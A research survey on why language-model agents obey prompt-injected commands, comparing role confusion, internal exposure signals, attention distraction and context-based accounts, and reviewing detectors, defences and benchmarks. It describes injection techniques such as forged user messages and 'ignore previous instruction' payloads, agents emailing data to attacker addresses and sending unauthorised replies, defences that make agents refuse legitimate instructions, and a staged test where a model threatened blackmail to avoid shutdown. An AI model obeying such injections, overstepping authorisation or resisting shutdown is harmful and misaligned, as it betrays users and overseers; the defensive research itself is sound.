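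The experiment shows that these models can resist the attacks when their reasoning starts from the right premise. The wording matters, since a general safety-first opening left attack success on Qwen3-8B at 42.5%. To follow the reminder, a model has to identify which tasks in its context came from the tool result. It could not do this reliably if all trace of the source had disappeared, so the result is evidence against the most extreme version of role confusion.

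Software outside the model read the exposure signal, and the model then received a reminder that stated in plain words what the signal was supposed to mean. The model could have responded to those words without using its own signal, so the result doesn't show that the signal influences the model's behaviour, or that a stronger signal would.

Role confusion also predicts that the reminder would work. The reminder names the source of the suspicious text, which is the information a confused model lacks, and it appears inside the model's own reasoning, the text that Ye and colleagues found models trust most. Both views predict this result, so it can't distinguish between them. Dong and colleagues also measured task completion only in runs without attacks, so it is unclear how often a model with the reminder ignored the attacker and still finished the user's task.

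The remaining failures are in some ways better evidence for a gap. Across 4,260 runs with different trigger thresholds, the researchers found 108 in which the attack succeeded even though the reminder was active. In one, the user wanted a French restaurant in Paris that was open on Sunday. The model began its reasoning with the reminder, compared the restaurants and correctly chose Breizh Café. Then, although nothing in its written reasoning led to this, it emailed its restaurant notes to the address the attacker had supplied, under the attacker's subject line.

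### Changing the signal itself

To test whether a registered command affects behaviour, researchers would have to change the internal signal without changing the text. Anthropic did this for a different kind of suspicion, using a staged scenario in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and finds material it could use to blackmail an executive who plans to shut it down. The model never attempted blackmail, and its internal patterns for "fake" and "fictional" were active early on. When the researchers switched off these and related patterns, it threatened blackmail in some runs. Silent recognition can therefore restrain a model, at least in that case. An equivalent test for prompt injection would remove the exposure signal and check whether a model that normally resists injected commands begins to obey them.

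*Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) examines a related signal that separates commands the model should carry out from commands that are only material to process. In Qwen-2.5-7B, a probe detected this distinction with an AUROC of 0.924 even when the formatting pointed to the wrong answer. Editing the signal changed the model's choice in a simple test with a weather tool and a calculator.

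On 240 attack runs in AgentDojo's Slack environment, where attacks succeeded 34.6% of the time, editing hidden states along the same direction made almost no difference. Editing along a direction that Yu and colleagues computed by comparing hijacked runs with resisted ones lowered attack success to 21.2%. These results fit the general claim that a model can represent a distinction that has little influence on its actions. They support Dong and colleagues' claim less strongly, because the signal is different and a direction from simple prompts may just transfer badly to long agent runs.

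### What the probe reads

A high AUROC doesn't show what the hidden states represent, so Dong and colleagues wrote 128 candidate descriptions, 96 about injection and 32 about unrelated matters. For each one, they inserted a question at the start of the model's reasoning, with the description as option A and its opposite as option B, and recorded the probability the model gave each letter. They then swapped the options, repeated the question and averaged the results, because models can favour a letter regardless of what it stands for.

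A description scores well if the model's belief in it rises and falls with the probe's output, and if that belief also predicts exposure. The score is

B = √(α · γ)

where α is the strength of the rank correlation between belief and probe, and γ is the AUROC with which belief predicts exposure, rescaled so that chance becomes 0 and perfection 1. On Qwen3-8B the best description was that a tool output contains a directive about how the model should respond. The correlation was 0.421 and the AUROC was 0.947, which rescales to 0.894, so B = √(0.421 × 0.894) ≈ 0.61.

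The table gives the best description for each model, and the rank of the obvious candidate, "Prompt-injection risk is present".

| Model | Attack success | Best description, in short | Rank of the obvious candidate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.1% | A tool output directs the model's response | 4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 15.8% | A tool result seems to contain malicious instructions | 3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 13.0% | The input tries to extract the model's prompt | 19 |
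| Qwen3.5-27B | 12.3% | A tool output directs the model's response | 28 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 3.0% | Untrusted content addresses the assistant | 4 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2.8% | Injected instructions may be influencing the planned response | 87 |
| Kimi-K3 | 1.5% | The model may be about to follow embedded instructions | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.4% | Injected instructions may be influencing the planned response | 8 |

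A general belief that an attack is under way was never the best description. Dong and colleagues take this to mean that the probes pick up more specific cues, which differ between models. This is mixed evidence for the gap view. The best description for Qwen3-8B is true of every injection but doesn't express suspicion, so a model that represents "this tool output tells me what to do" and then complies has not ignored a warning.

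The ranks exaggerate the differences, though. On Qwen3-8B, the obvious candidate scored 0.571, close to the top score of 0.613. It scored 0.464 on both Gemma and Qwen3.5-9B, but ranked 87th on Gemma and 19th on Qwen3.5-9B because Gemma gave high scores to many more descriptions. The top-ranked description on Qwen3.5-9B is also odd, because AgentDojo's attackers mostly want things like payments and messages. That model may agree with any statement that something is wrong with the input.

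For the three models that were hardest to hijack, the best descriptions all concern the model's own next step. Attacks on these models succeeded 1.6% of the time on average, against 13.6% for the other five. Dong and colleagues suggest that the signal protects a model when it is tied to planning the next action. The hypothesis is attractive, but it rests on only three models, which are also the three largest in the set. Qwen3.5-2B was nearly as hard to hijack as Gemma, even though its best description was of a different kind. However, its answers were less reliable, and it may resist some attacks only because it can't carry them out.

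Another weakness of the method is that asking a model whether an injection is influencing it introduces that idea into its reasoning, and the model may work out the answer only then. The scores measure what a model can say when asked, which may be more than it represents when it isn't asked.

### Whether both views can hold

A model could represent a command as coming from the user and as suspicious at the same time, since a hidden state has thousands of numbers, enough to encode both. The two kinds of probe also read different tokens. A role probe reads the tokens of the injected command and measures which role they resemble, while an exposure probe reads a token at the start of the model's turn and measures whether such a command has just appeared.

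The exposure probe might even be partly detecting role confusion. Injected commands often sound like a user, unlike most ordinary tool results. If later tokens carry some trace of that difference, a probe trained to separate the two cases will use it. High exposure scores are therefore not evidence that the model has identified the source correctly.

Gupta and Tembey ran both kinds of probe on the same prompts, and their results fit this overlap. On both of their models, the exposure signal was stronger for attacks that worked than for attacks that failed. Its AUROC against clean prompts was 0.873 for obeyed commands and 0.812 for ignored ones on Qwen, and 0.855 and 0.615 on Gemma. If the signal were mainly a protective suspicion, it should be stronger for attacks that fail. The role probe's signal was also stronger for attacks that worked. Gupta and Tembey suggest that a model may first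 represent a command as present or suspicious, and that a separate stage then allows the command to shape the response. Attacks that work may also just be worded more forcefully, which could raise both signals without either causing obedience.

The two views conflict over how often a model obeys a command that it correctly represents as a stranger's. Dong and colleagues' view requires such cases to be common, while Ye and colleagues' view requires them to be rare. The best candidates are the 298 turns in which Qwen3-8B recognised a risk but did not defend itself, but Dong and colleagues did not measure Userness in those turns. Edelman and colleagues' test of two other open models is evidence for Ye and colleagues' view, since those models misattributed only the injections that had succeeded.

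The gap view also leaves open why some injected commands succeed and others fail, which role confusion explains. In the agent experiment by Ye and colleagues, every attempt exposed the model to the same command, so exposure can't account for the difference. The command almost always failed when its Userness was lowest and usually succeeded when it was highest. If models commonly obeyed commands they correctly identified as coming from someone other than the user, the attempts with low Userness should also have succeeded fairly often. At least on gpt-oss-20b, it seems that the model can register a command and either obey it or not, and that the command's resemblance to the user's text better predicts which will happen.

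## The view that the command which draws attention is the one obeyed

Attention might explain why a model obeys some of the injected commands it registers and not others. An attention head's weights add up to 1, so text that strongly matches the head's query leaves less weight for the rest of the context, including the user's request. On this view, the model obeys an injected command when that command draws more attention than the user's request does.

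### The distraction effect

Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) reported the pattern behind this idea in *Attention Tracker*. They gave Llama-3-8B short tasks, such as judging the attitude of a sentence, and planted commands in some of the material. They measured attention from the prompt's last token. On clean prompts, some heads put much of this attention on the original instruction. When the material contained an injected command, the same heads shifted attention from the instruction to the command. This shift, which they call the distraction effect, was clearest in the early and middle layers.

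The researchers compared several attack wordings, from a bare command to one that combined line breaks, a fake answer to the original task and a request to ignore earlier instructions. The more often a wording succeeded, the less attention the original instruction received. They took this as an explanation of why models drop the original task. But they compared only a handful of wordings, and more forceful wording could cause both the shift in attention and the obedience.

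### How Attention Tracker works

Attention Tracker reduces the effect to one number per prompt. For each head h, it adds up the weights α that the last token gives to the tokens i of the instruction I:

Attn_h(I) = Σ_{i in I} α_i

Only some heads show the effect, so Hung and colleagues first select them, once for each model. They had GPT-4 write 30 random sentences and used "Say" plus a random word as the instruction. For the attacked versions, they appended a command to ignore the previous instruction and say something else. They then computed each head's mean μ and standard deviation σ on the clean and attacked prompts, and kept the head if

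μ_clean − kσ_clean > μ_attack + kσ_attack

with k = 4. The table applies this rule to three heads with invented numbers.

| Head | Clean mean (SD) | Attack mean (SD) | Clean mean − 4 SD | Attack mean + 4 SD | Kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.70 (0.05) | 0.20 (0.04) | 0.50 | 0.36 | Yes |
| B | 0.60 (0.03) | 0.25 (0.05) | 0.48 | 0.45 | Yes |
| C | 0.65 (0.10) | 0.30 (0.08) | 0.25 | 0.62 | No |

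The means of heads B and C both fall by 0.35 under attack, but head C varies too much from prompt to prompt to be reliable.

For a new prompt, the detector averages Attn_h(I) over the kept heads to get the focus score, and flags the prompt if the score is below a threshold. Suppose there are two kept heads and the threshold is 0.45. If the heads' values for a prompt are 0.30 and 0.26, the focus score is 0.28 and the detector flags the prompt. If the values are 0.66 and 0.58, the score is 0.62 and the prompt passes.

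Hung and colleagues tested five models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The AUROC was 0.99 or 1.00 on Open-Prompt-Injection, a set of short language tasks with planted commands, and 0.97 to 0.99 on a second set from the company deepset. On Llama-3-8B, the rule kept about three of the model's 1,024 heads (0.3%) and reached an AUROC of 0.986 on the deepset data, compared with 0.821 when averaging over all heads.

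### Commands that conflict with the task

Some instructions in tool results are legitimate. In *AlignSentinel*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a grammar checker that tells a writing assistant to use the active voice. A detector that treats every instruction as an attack would block this advice. They therefore trained a classifier to distinguish between text with an instruction that conflicts with the task, text with a compatible instruction, and text with no instruction.

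Attention Tracker uses the attention of one token in a few heads, while AlignSentinel uses the attention that every token of the tool result pays to every token of the user's request, in all heads and layers. For direct attacks, AlignSentinel uses the attention from the user's message to the system prompt. Each pair of tokens yields one number per head. The simpler version of AlignSentinel averages these numbers over all pairs and passes the result to a small neural network. The other version processes each pair before averaging.

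Jia and colleagues had GPT-4o write a benchmark that covers eight areas, such as coding and shopping, with ten agents in each. They trained their detector on eight agents per area and tested it on the other two. On Qwen3-8B, both versions of the detector missed at most 1% of attacks in every area and raised false alarms on at most 1% of harmless inputs. Attention Tracker missed between 1% and 49% of indirect attacks and between 49% and 95% of direct ones.

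AlignSentinel had the advantage of training on similar agents, but it also did well on data less like its training data. When the researchers trained the simpler version on four areas and tested it on the other four, it missed at most 4% of indirect attacks, with a false alarm rate of up to 8%. On IHEval, an independent benchmark of conflicting instructions, it missed 0% to 3% of conflicts in tool results and 10% to 16% of conflicts between system and user.

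The direct attacks are the more informative test of what attention patterns contain. In these attacks, the user's message either repeats or contradicts a rule in the system prompt. Both kinds of message are about the same subject, so the classifier can't separate them just by detecting off-topic text. But Jia and colleagues labelled the texts by content and did not train the classifier on whether the model obeyed, so their results don't show whether attention is related to obedience.

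Attention can also show where an injected command is. Zhong, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, trained a detector on the attention from the model's response to each token of outside text. The detector smooths scores across neighbouring tokens, deletes suspicious tokens and reports an injection if it finds enough of them in a row. The agent can then continue with the cleaned text instead of abandoning the task.

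### Attention when the attack fails

If diverted attention caused obedience, it should be greater in attacks that work than in attacks that fail. Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, tested this more directly than Hung and colleagues by recording whether the model obeyed each injected command. For each head, they computed the share of attention on the instruction, counting only attention to the instruction and the outside data:

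ρ = S_instruction / (S_instruction + S_data)

A head that gives 0.3 of its attention to the instruction, 0.1 to the data and 0.6 to formatting tokens has a ratio of 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. Qin and colleagues trained two linear probes on the ratios of all heads. The existence probe separates clean prompts from attacked ones. The breach probe is trained only on attacked prompts and separates successful attacks from failed ones. Both use a penalty that sets most weights to zero, so the remaining weights show which heads each probe relies on. The full detector rejects a prompt only if both probes' scores exceed their thresholds.

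They ran six open models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on four tasks. They also varied the developer's instruction in six steps, from a bare request to a version that repeats the task after the data and warns against commands inside it. The existence probe and Attention Tracker both detected injections with an AUROC of 1.000 on every model. But the existence score had an AUROC of only 0.707 for predicting which attacks would work, while the breach probe averaged 0.953.

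The clearest evidence that the distraction effect is not enough to cause obedience comes from Qwen3-8B on a sentiment task. With the two most protective instructions, all 500 attacks failed, yet Attention Tracker flagged every one of them. Attention had moved away from the instruction in the heads that Attention Tracker monitors, but the model still followed the instruction. The full BASIS detector rejected one of these 500 failed attacks with one of the two instructions and none with the other. Across all six instructions, at most 3.8% of attacks both worked and got past BASIS.

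The two probes also rely on different heads. On Qwen3-8B, the existence probe typically needs about 10 heads, mostly ones whose attention moves towards the data during an attack, while the breach probe uses 100 to 300. When Mistral-Nemo summarised texts, the existence probe used seven heads, mostly in shallow layers, and the breach probe used 149, mainly in middle and deep layers. This fits a result in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026), where an injection was detectable at every layer but changing the hidden states affected obedience mainly in late layers.

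Given these results, the view could still hold in a narrower form, in which obedience depends on how a larger set of later heads divide their attention. In one deep head of Qwen3-8B, the original instruction kept most of the attention when attacks failed and lost much of it when they worked. But the breach probe gives about as many heads positive weights as negative weights, which Qin and colleagues take to mean that some heads attend more to the original instruction when the model obeys the attacker. The sign of a weight is weak evidence about any single head when the probe combines hundreds of correlated heads, but the pattern does not look as if the model simply obeys the command that gets the most attention.

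The breach probe was weaker on translation, where its AUROC was 0.919 and the full detector rejected 31% of the attacks that would have failed anyway. An attacker can also weaken the probe by optimising against it. Its average score closely follows the actual attack success rate, so it is still useful for comparing instructions before release. Repeating the task and adding a safety warning lowered that rate by 30 to 70 percentage points in most combinations of model and task.

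### Attention in agents

All of these attention results except AlignSentinel's come from short tasks. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kawasaki and Lee, October 2026) contains the first published test of Attention Tracker on AgentDojo. Kawasaki and Lee used the same five models as Hung and colleagues and measured attention when the agent processed the tool result containing the injected command. They followed Attention Tracker's public code, which uses a ratio like the one in BASIS instead of the sum described in the original paper.

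They also tested their own variant, AttnDA, which uses every head and gives each one a weight. The weight is larger when the head's average ratio differs more between clean and attacked prompts, and smaller when the ratio varies more within each group. It can be positive or negative, so AttnDA can also use heads that attend more to the user's request under attack. The table gives average AUROCs over the five models, first with Hung and colleagues' artificial sentences as training data and then with separate examples from each test set.

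| Test set | Attention Tracker, artificial sentences | Attention Tracker, same test set | AttnDA, artificial sentences | AttnDA, same test set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| deepset (short prompts) | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| AgentDojo | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| InjecAgent (simulated tools) | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| LLMail-Inject (emails) | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.89 |

Attention heads chosen on artificial sentences work for short prompts and fairly well for emails, but are nearly useless on AgentDojo. A better threshold wouldn't help, because on Llama-3-8B the focus scores of clean and attacked runs largely overlap. Choosing new heads from AgentDojo data barely helps. AttnDA does much better with that data, so the attention patterns do contain a signal that Attention Tracker's rule doesn't capture.

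Kawasaki and Lee looked for the reason in Qwen2-1.5B. On AgentDojo, 41.7% of the model's attention heads attended more to the user's request under attack, the opposite of the distraction effect. These heads accounted for 27.1% of AttnDA's total squared weight, compared with at most 3.6% on the other datasets. Attention Tracker's rule discards all such heads. The weights AttnDA learned on AgentDojo also had almost nothing in common with those it learned on the other datasets.

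The AgentDojo sample has only 51 cases from the bank and Slack environments, so the exact values are uncertain. About a quarter of the heads in the Qwen2 analysis did not keep a stable sign when the researchers resampled the data. The evidence that Attention Tracker fails on agents is therefore stronger than the evidence for why it fails. Kawasaki and Lee did not separate successful attacks from failed ones. If most failed, the missing distraction effect would be a problem for the detector but not for the view, which is about attacks that succeed.

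Attention detectors are also awkward to run. Fast attention code computes each head's result without storing its full table of weights, so a detector needs either slower code or a modified version of the fast code. In Kawasaki and Lee's tests, returning the weights raised peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes for an input of 2,048 tokens, while a detector that used hidden states needed 2.2 gigabytes. The tables grow with the square of the input length, so an agent with a long history would need far more memory. Attention Tracker and AttnDA use only the last token's weights, and code that stored only those would avoid most of the increase. Hybrid models are harder to handle because most of their layers replace full attention with a running summary of earlier text. The summary has no separate weight for each token, so a detector has only a few layers to work with.

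### Whether diverted attention causes obedience

Only experiments that change attention can show whether it causes obedience. But attention is the only way information moves between tokens in a standard model, so cutting off all attention to a web page would stop the model from summarising the page as well as from obeying it. A useful experiment therefore has to reduce obedience while leaving the model able to read the page.

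*Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this view. Its method marks each token as trusted, untrusted or formatting, with tool results as untrusted. Each attention head has learned multipliers between 0 and 1 that scale its attention from one kind of text to another, and the weights are then rescaled to add up to 1. For example, a head might divide its attention equally between the user's request and an injected command. Multipliers of 1 and 0.1 would change these weights to 0.5 and 0.05, and after rescaling the request would have 91% of the attention.

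The researchers trained only the multipliers, 18,432 numbers for gpt-oss-20b. Each training example paired a response that follows the user with one that follows an injected command, and training rewarded the first. On Llama-3.3-70B, this training reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 23.1% to 0.9%. The share of user tasks that the model completed under attack rose from 36.2% to 52.4%, so it could still use the tool results.

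They also tried a cruder change on gpt-oss-20b, reducing attention to untrusted text by the same amount in every head, without any training. The first column below shows the share of its usual attention weight that untrusted text kept relative to other text, before rescaling.

| Weight left on untrusted text | AgentDojo: attack success | AgentDojo: user tasks done under attack | AgentDyn: attack success | AgentDyn: user tasks done under attack |
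| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24% in every head | 11.1% | 60.8% | 24.3% | 50.5% |
| 9% in every head | 1.5% | 50.8% | 5.0% | 31.6% |
| 4% in every head | below 0.4% | 22.6% | below 0.4% | 2.7% |
| Learned separately for each head | 1.1% | 59.6% | 8.9% | 50.2% |

The model obeys less as attention to untrusted text falls and nothing else about the model or the prompt changes, which is good evidence that attention to the injected command contributes to obedience. In the last row, the learned multipliers prevent most attacks with little harm to the user's task, which indicates that obeying a text and reading it depend partly on different heads. The separation is incomplete, because on AgentDyn without attacks the multipliers lowered Llama-3.3-70B's task completion from 33.7% to 18.3%, probably by also blocking helpful outside instructions.

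More attention to an injected command does not always favour the attacker. Training set the multipliers to reduce attention to untrusted text in most heads but increase it in a minority. Shilov and colleagues tested the two groups separately by having gpt-oss-20b summarise emails and point out any injected commands. The model pointed out 28.2% of the commands with only the increases, compared with 11.0% without any multipliers and 3.6% with only the reductions. Attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time in every version. Some heads evidently help the model recognise an attack by attending to the command, so a defence that hides the command can also stop the model from warning the user.

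Smaller interventions have had weaker effects. In *IterInject*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that injections drew more attention from Qwen3.5-27B as an optimiser refined them. Blocking the model's attention to the injected text in middle-to-late layers reversed 9 of 28 successful hijacks.

A similar experiment on jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get a model to fulfil harmful requests, gives the view less support. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) found that wrapping a harmful request in persuasive text drew attention to the wrapper, but by the same amount whether the model complied or refused. Partly rescaling selected attention heads had weak and inconsistent effects, even for heads that mattered causally. Completely switching off the best-ranked heads reduced compliance much more, while mostly leaving harmless behaviour intact. These heads therefore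 affect compliance, but the amount of attention on the wrapper doesn't explain whether the model complies.

The amount of attention can also mislead because it doesn't show what a head copies. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026), researchers altered a model's hidden states to insert a false name, leaving the true name in the prompt. Heads that normally copy names still attended to the true name at least as strongly as before, but they passed on the false one. On unaltered prompts, the last few tokens before the reply accounted for only 6% to 8% of the attention to the true topic, yet in a 7-billion-parameter model they carried most of the topic's causal effect.

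*Important You should give me full credits!* (2026), a study of attacks on automatic grading, found that defensive instructions that received more attention did not necessarily suppress the attack better. The researchers suggest that a warning placed after the injected command has less chance to shape how the model first interprets that command, however much attention the warning gets later.

Attention may also contribute to role confusion. Shilov and colleagues applied the role probes of Ye and colleagues to gpt-oss-20b with and without the multipliers. With the multipliers, the probe scored tool results as more like tool results, and the Userness of injected commands fell. Some of this change is expected by design, because the multipliers depend on labels supplied from outside and a probe can detect their effect on the hidden states. Still, one would expect this result if the model infers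 a command's source partly from what its attention heads bring in from the surrounding text. In that case, changing attention could prevent obedience by correcting the model's mistake about the command's source, as well as by giving the user's request more weight than the injected command.

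## The view that only context makes a text a command

On the fourth view, whether a sentence is a command or data depends on its context. The earlier explanations of why a model obeys injected text assume that the text is a command. But an agent that finds "Please return the signed form by Friday" in an inbox should report it if the user wants a summary, and act on it if the user wants outstanding paperwork dealt with. On this view, a model goes wrong when it misjudges how a text relates to the user's request and the setting, and knowing where the text came from is only part of that judgement.

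### One email, two requests

Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, state the idea formally. A context C is a sequence of messages, each with a privilege level set by the instruction hierarchy. Each message m has two components:

- The instruction component, ψ_I(m, C), is the behaviour the message calls for. It can be a directive, which asks for an action, or a constraint, which limits what the model may do.
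- The data component, ψ_D(m, C), is the content the model processes without acting on it.

A message's instruction and data components both depend on the context C as well as the message m, and either component can be empty. In one example, a system prompt forbids sharing project details with anyone outside a company called ACME. Someone emails from an outside address to ask when the next model will be released. If the user asks for a summary of new emails, the email's instruction component is empty and its question is just data. If the user asks the agent to respond to new emails, the same email under the same system prompt calls for a reply with the release date.

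The agent collects all the instruction components and drops any that conflict with one of higher privilege. The second case has three: keep project details inside ACME, respond to new emails, and tell this sender the release date. The last conflicts with the first, so the agent should reply without giving the date. If the sender had asked for the office's opening hours, the agent should have answered, even though that request would also have come from a stranger in a tool result.

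Few system prompts explicitly forbid uploading a secrets file while writing a summary. Kariyappa and Suh cover such cases by counting an action as a conflict when it goes beyond what the higher-privilege parties authorised. Their definition relies mainly on this clause to cover prompt injection, but it doesn't include a way to determine what a casual request authorises.

### When the source doesn't settle the matter

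Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, approach the same problem through contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. In that theory, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on the sender, the receiver, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the conditions under which it may flow. For an agent, those conditions become the authority under which it acts. An injection misrepresents one of these five factors. For example, a fake system label gives a false sender, and an invented approval gives a false authority.

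One of their experiments has no attacker. In each of 100 scenarios, a colleague's email contains one request the user has authorised, such as creating a ticket, and one the user has not, such as confirming a commitment to an outside supplier. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent the unauthorised message in 6% of scenarios, compared with 34% for GPT-5.4 and 65% for GPT-5.2. When the user added that external messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. Some of the original failures may have been fair readings of a vague instruction. But the two requests share an author and a role tag, so even a model that identified every source perfectly would have to tell them apart by what the user had authorised.

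Another experiment measured how much models rely on the user's request. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that differ in one clause. In one version, the clause claims that someone has already authorised the assistant to reply, while in the other it says that an automated reply would be fine. When the user had asked only for a task such as a summary, Llama-3.3-70B still replied to 54.0% of the emails with the false claim and 49.8% of the others. When the user had authorised replies, it replied to over 97% of both. The user's authorisation raised the reply rate by 44 to 48 percentage points, while the claim in the email changed it by about four at most. The model takes the user's request into account, but not nearly enough. The system prompt probably contributed to the unauthorised replies, because it told the agent to send emails whenever appropriate, without checking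 with the user.

### Why no policy can prevent every injection

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also argue that some injections will always be possible unless the agent refuses legitimate requests too. They prove a conditional version of this. The agent's observation o consists of information it has verified and information it has not. Its policy gives the probability π(o, a) that it takes action a after observing o. The theorem assumes two possible states of the world:

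- In the first state, a is appropriate.
- In the second, a is inappropriate, and an attacker could have produced the unverified information without contradicting anything the agent has verified.

It also assumes that the agent observes the same o in both states, so the agent must take action a with the same probability p = π(o, a) in both. It carries out the attack with probability p and blocks the legitimate action with probability 1 − p. These error rates add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more. If the policy is deterministic, one of the errors is certain.

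Suppose someone emails an agent to ask for a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. If the agent can't check the approval and pays such claims 20% of the time, it will pay 20% of the fraudulent claims and refuse 80% of the genuine ones.

The proof takes three lines, so the argument depends on whether such pairs of states exist. The theorem doesn't show that they exist in every deployment, as Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge. A trusted check on the approval would distinguish the two states, and the theorem would no longer apply to them. The researchers argue informally that some ambiguity will remain, because an attacker can keep inventing contexts and each check covers only some of them.

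The theorem does not apply to the crudest attacks. If a web page can never authorise an upload of the secrets file, no legitimate state looks the same to the agent as the attack, so the agent can refuse every such upload without blocking a legitimate one. The argument matters for agents that must sometimes act on claims they can't verify. Even these agents can choose which error to make, for example by refusing all unverified payments. They can also ask the user, though this makes them somewhat less autonomous.

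The attack results show that the problem arises in practice. An automated attacker rewrote emails for 150 scenarios in which the user had not authorised any reply, with up to 45 tries per scenario. It got Claude Sonnet 4.6 to send an email in 96.7% of them, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. The most common successful approach was to forge an earlier message from the user, which the model accepted as the user's permission. This is also role confusion, but reading the role tags correctly would not have shown whether the message was genuine, because a real forwarded message from the user would have arrived inside the same tool tags.

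Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, reach an impossibility result from a different premise. If trusted and untrusted text can produce the same internal representations, no method can always recover the source from those representations. When the two sources are equally likely, the lowest possible error rate is half the overlap between their distributions of representations, so a 10% overlap means at least 5% errors. This limit disappears if the architecture enforces a separation between the sources. The problem of the unverifiable refund would remain, because the agent could be certain that the claim came from an email and still not know whether it was true.

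### Giving tool text no authority

One objection to the whole view is that the software assembling the context can identify which text came from a tool, so a model could in principle treat all such text as data, regardless of how it relates to the task.

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) builds this distinction into the model's input. The method rotates the initial vectors of data tokens by 90 degrees, two numbers at a time, so that (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). The same word therefore enters the network in different forms in instructions and in data. After ordinary training that included no attacks, average attack success fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of injections and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. The rotation clearly marks which tokens are data, but the model still has to learn what to do with that mark. The design also assumes that emails are always data, which suits a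 program that only summarises them.

A stricter approach enforces the rule outside the model. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves a security guarantee for agents that fix their plan before reading untrusted text and then permanently lose access to any tool an injection could misuse. The proof relies on assumptions about how the model obeys injections. It excludes agents whose model chooses each step as it goes, because they have no fixed plan to compare with.

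The drawback is that users often want an agent to follow instructions it finds along the way, such as a checkout page's request to log in first. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which all 60 user tasks depend on at least one helpful instruction from a third party. The table shows how several defences performed with GPT-4o.

| Defence | User tasks done without attacks | Attack success |
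| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| ProtectAI (filters tool results) | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| PIGuard (filters tool results) | 10.0% | 1.7% |
| CaMeL (turns the request into a fixed program) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DRIFT (starts from a plan but can revise it) | 30.0% | 0.8% |

The filters failed because they could not tell helpful instructions from injected ones. CaMeL's score of zero is harder to interpret because every task also requires the agent to change its plan in response to what it finds. A fixed program can't do that, whether or not the new information is an instruction. Only 6 of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo require such a change, so the same defences look much better there.

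Training can make a model similarly overcautious. In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) asked a model to change a password, which required a verification code that the model could look up with its tools. The original model found the code and changed the password, while a version trained against injections stopped and asked the user for the code. Dhouib and colleagues suggest that such training constantly penalises following tool text and seldom rewards it.

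Their own method trains a model to respond to a context containing an injection as the original model would have responded without the injection. In many of the training tasks, the agent must act on guidance from a tool. On AgentDojo, the method cut attack success on a Gemma model from 39.5% to 1.0% and lowered ordinary task completion by only one percentage point. A model can evidently learn to use legitimate guidance and still resist ordinary injections. But the generator that wrote the training attacks had no access to the user's request, and the tests used fixed attacks, so neither set is likely to include many injections tailored to look like part of the task.

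Under the companies' own rules, text such as tool outputs and shared emails has no authority by default, but the model must also judge the context. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lets a user delegate authority to tool outputs, even implicitly. For example, someone who asks for a new software feature normally wants the agent to follow the project's README file. The agent should ignore tool instructions that are clearly unrelated to the task, follow those that are clearly intended and low in risk, and ask the user when an instruction might be intended but could do serious damage. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says Claude should treat instructions in a shared email as information and weigh them in light of what the people it works for have asked.

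This suggests a better version of the reply, in which only the user has authority and the email is only evidence of what the user wants done. But the model must still decide what the request covers, and it is hard to write rules for that. Under the rules of *AgentWatcher* (2026), a system that monitors agents for injections, instructions in an email from Alice do not count as an injection if the user asked the agent to read the email. OpenAI gives the opposite advice for a similar case. If a user tells the agent to follow a company wiki page that an attacker has altered, the agent should question suspicious steps even though the user named the source.

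### What an internal signal would have to represent

If this view is right, a feature that means "this is an instruction" can't be enough to detect injections, because it would also respond to the requests in ordinary emails and to the to-do notes and formatting hints that *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) lists as common in working documents. A sufficient signal would have to represent whom the text addresses, what the user asked for, and whether the two fit. It would have to do this for each request separately, because one email can contain both an authorised and an unauthorised request.

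It also matters which token researchers probe, because a token's hidden state can't reflect anything that comes after it. If an agent opens an email after receiving the user's request, the email's hidden states can reflect that request. If the user pastes the email first and writes the request below it, they can't, so researchers have to probe a later token to find out whether the model is meant to answer a question in the email or report it.

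Models can sometimes judge whether a request fits its context when asked. Kariyappa and Suh told Gemma-4-31B to answer only in English and later asked it for French. With eight unrelated exchanges in between, the model never kept to English, but it detected the conflict almost perfectly when asked about it directly. This conflict is easy to detect, and the question itself may have prompted the model to compare the two instructions.

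Even a signal for authorisation can fail if the model misidentifies the source of a text. *The Agent Knew* (2026) tested an internal readout of whether an agent's action is authorised, using AgentDojo attacks signed in the user's name. At a threshold that flagged 10% of harmless actions, the readout flagged only 7% of the injected ones on gpt-oss and 9% on Gemma-4. The agents' reasoning showed that they mistook the injected text for the user's own instruction, so the actions seemed authorised to them. Role confusion is therefore still a problem on the contextual view, because a model has to identify the sender correctly to get the context right.

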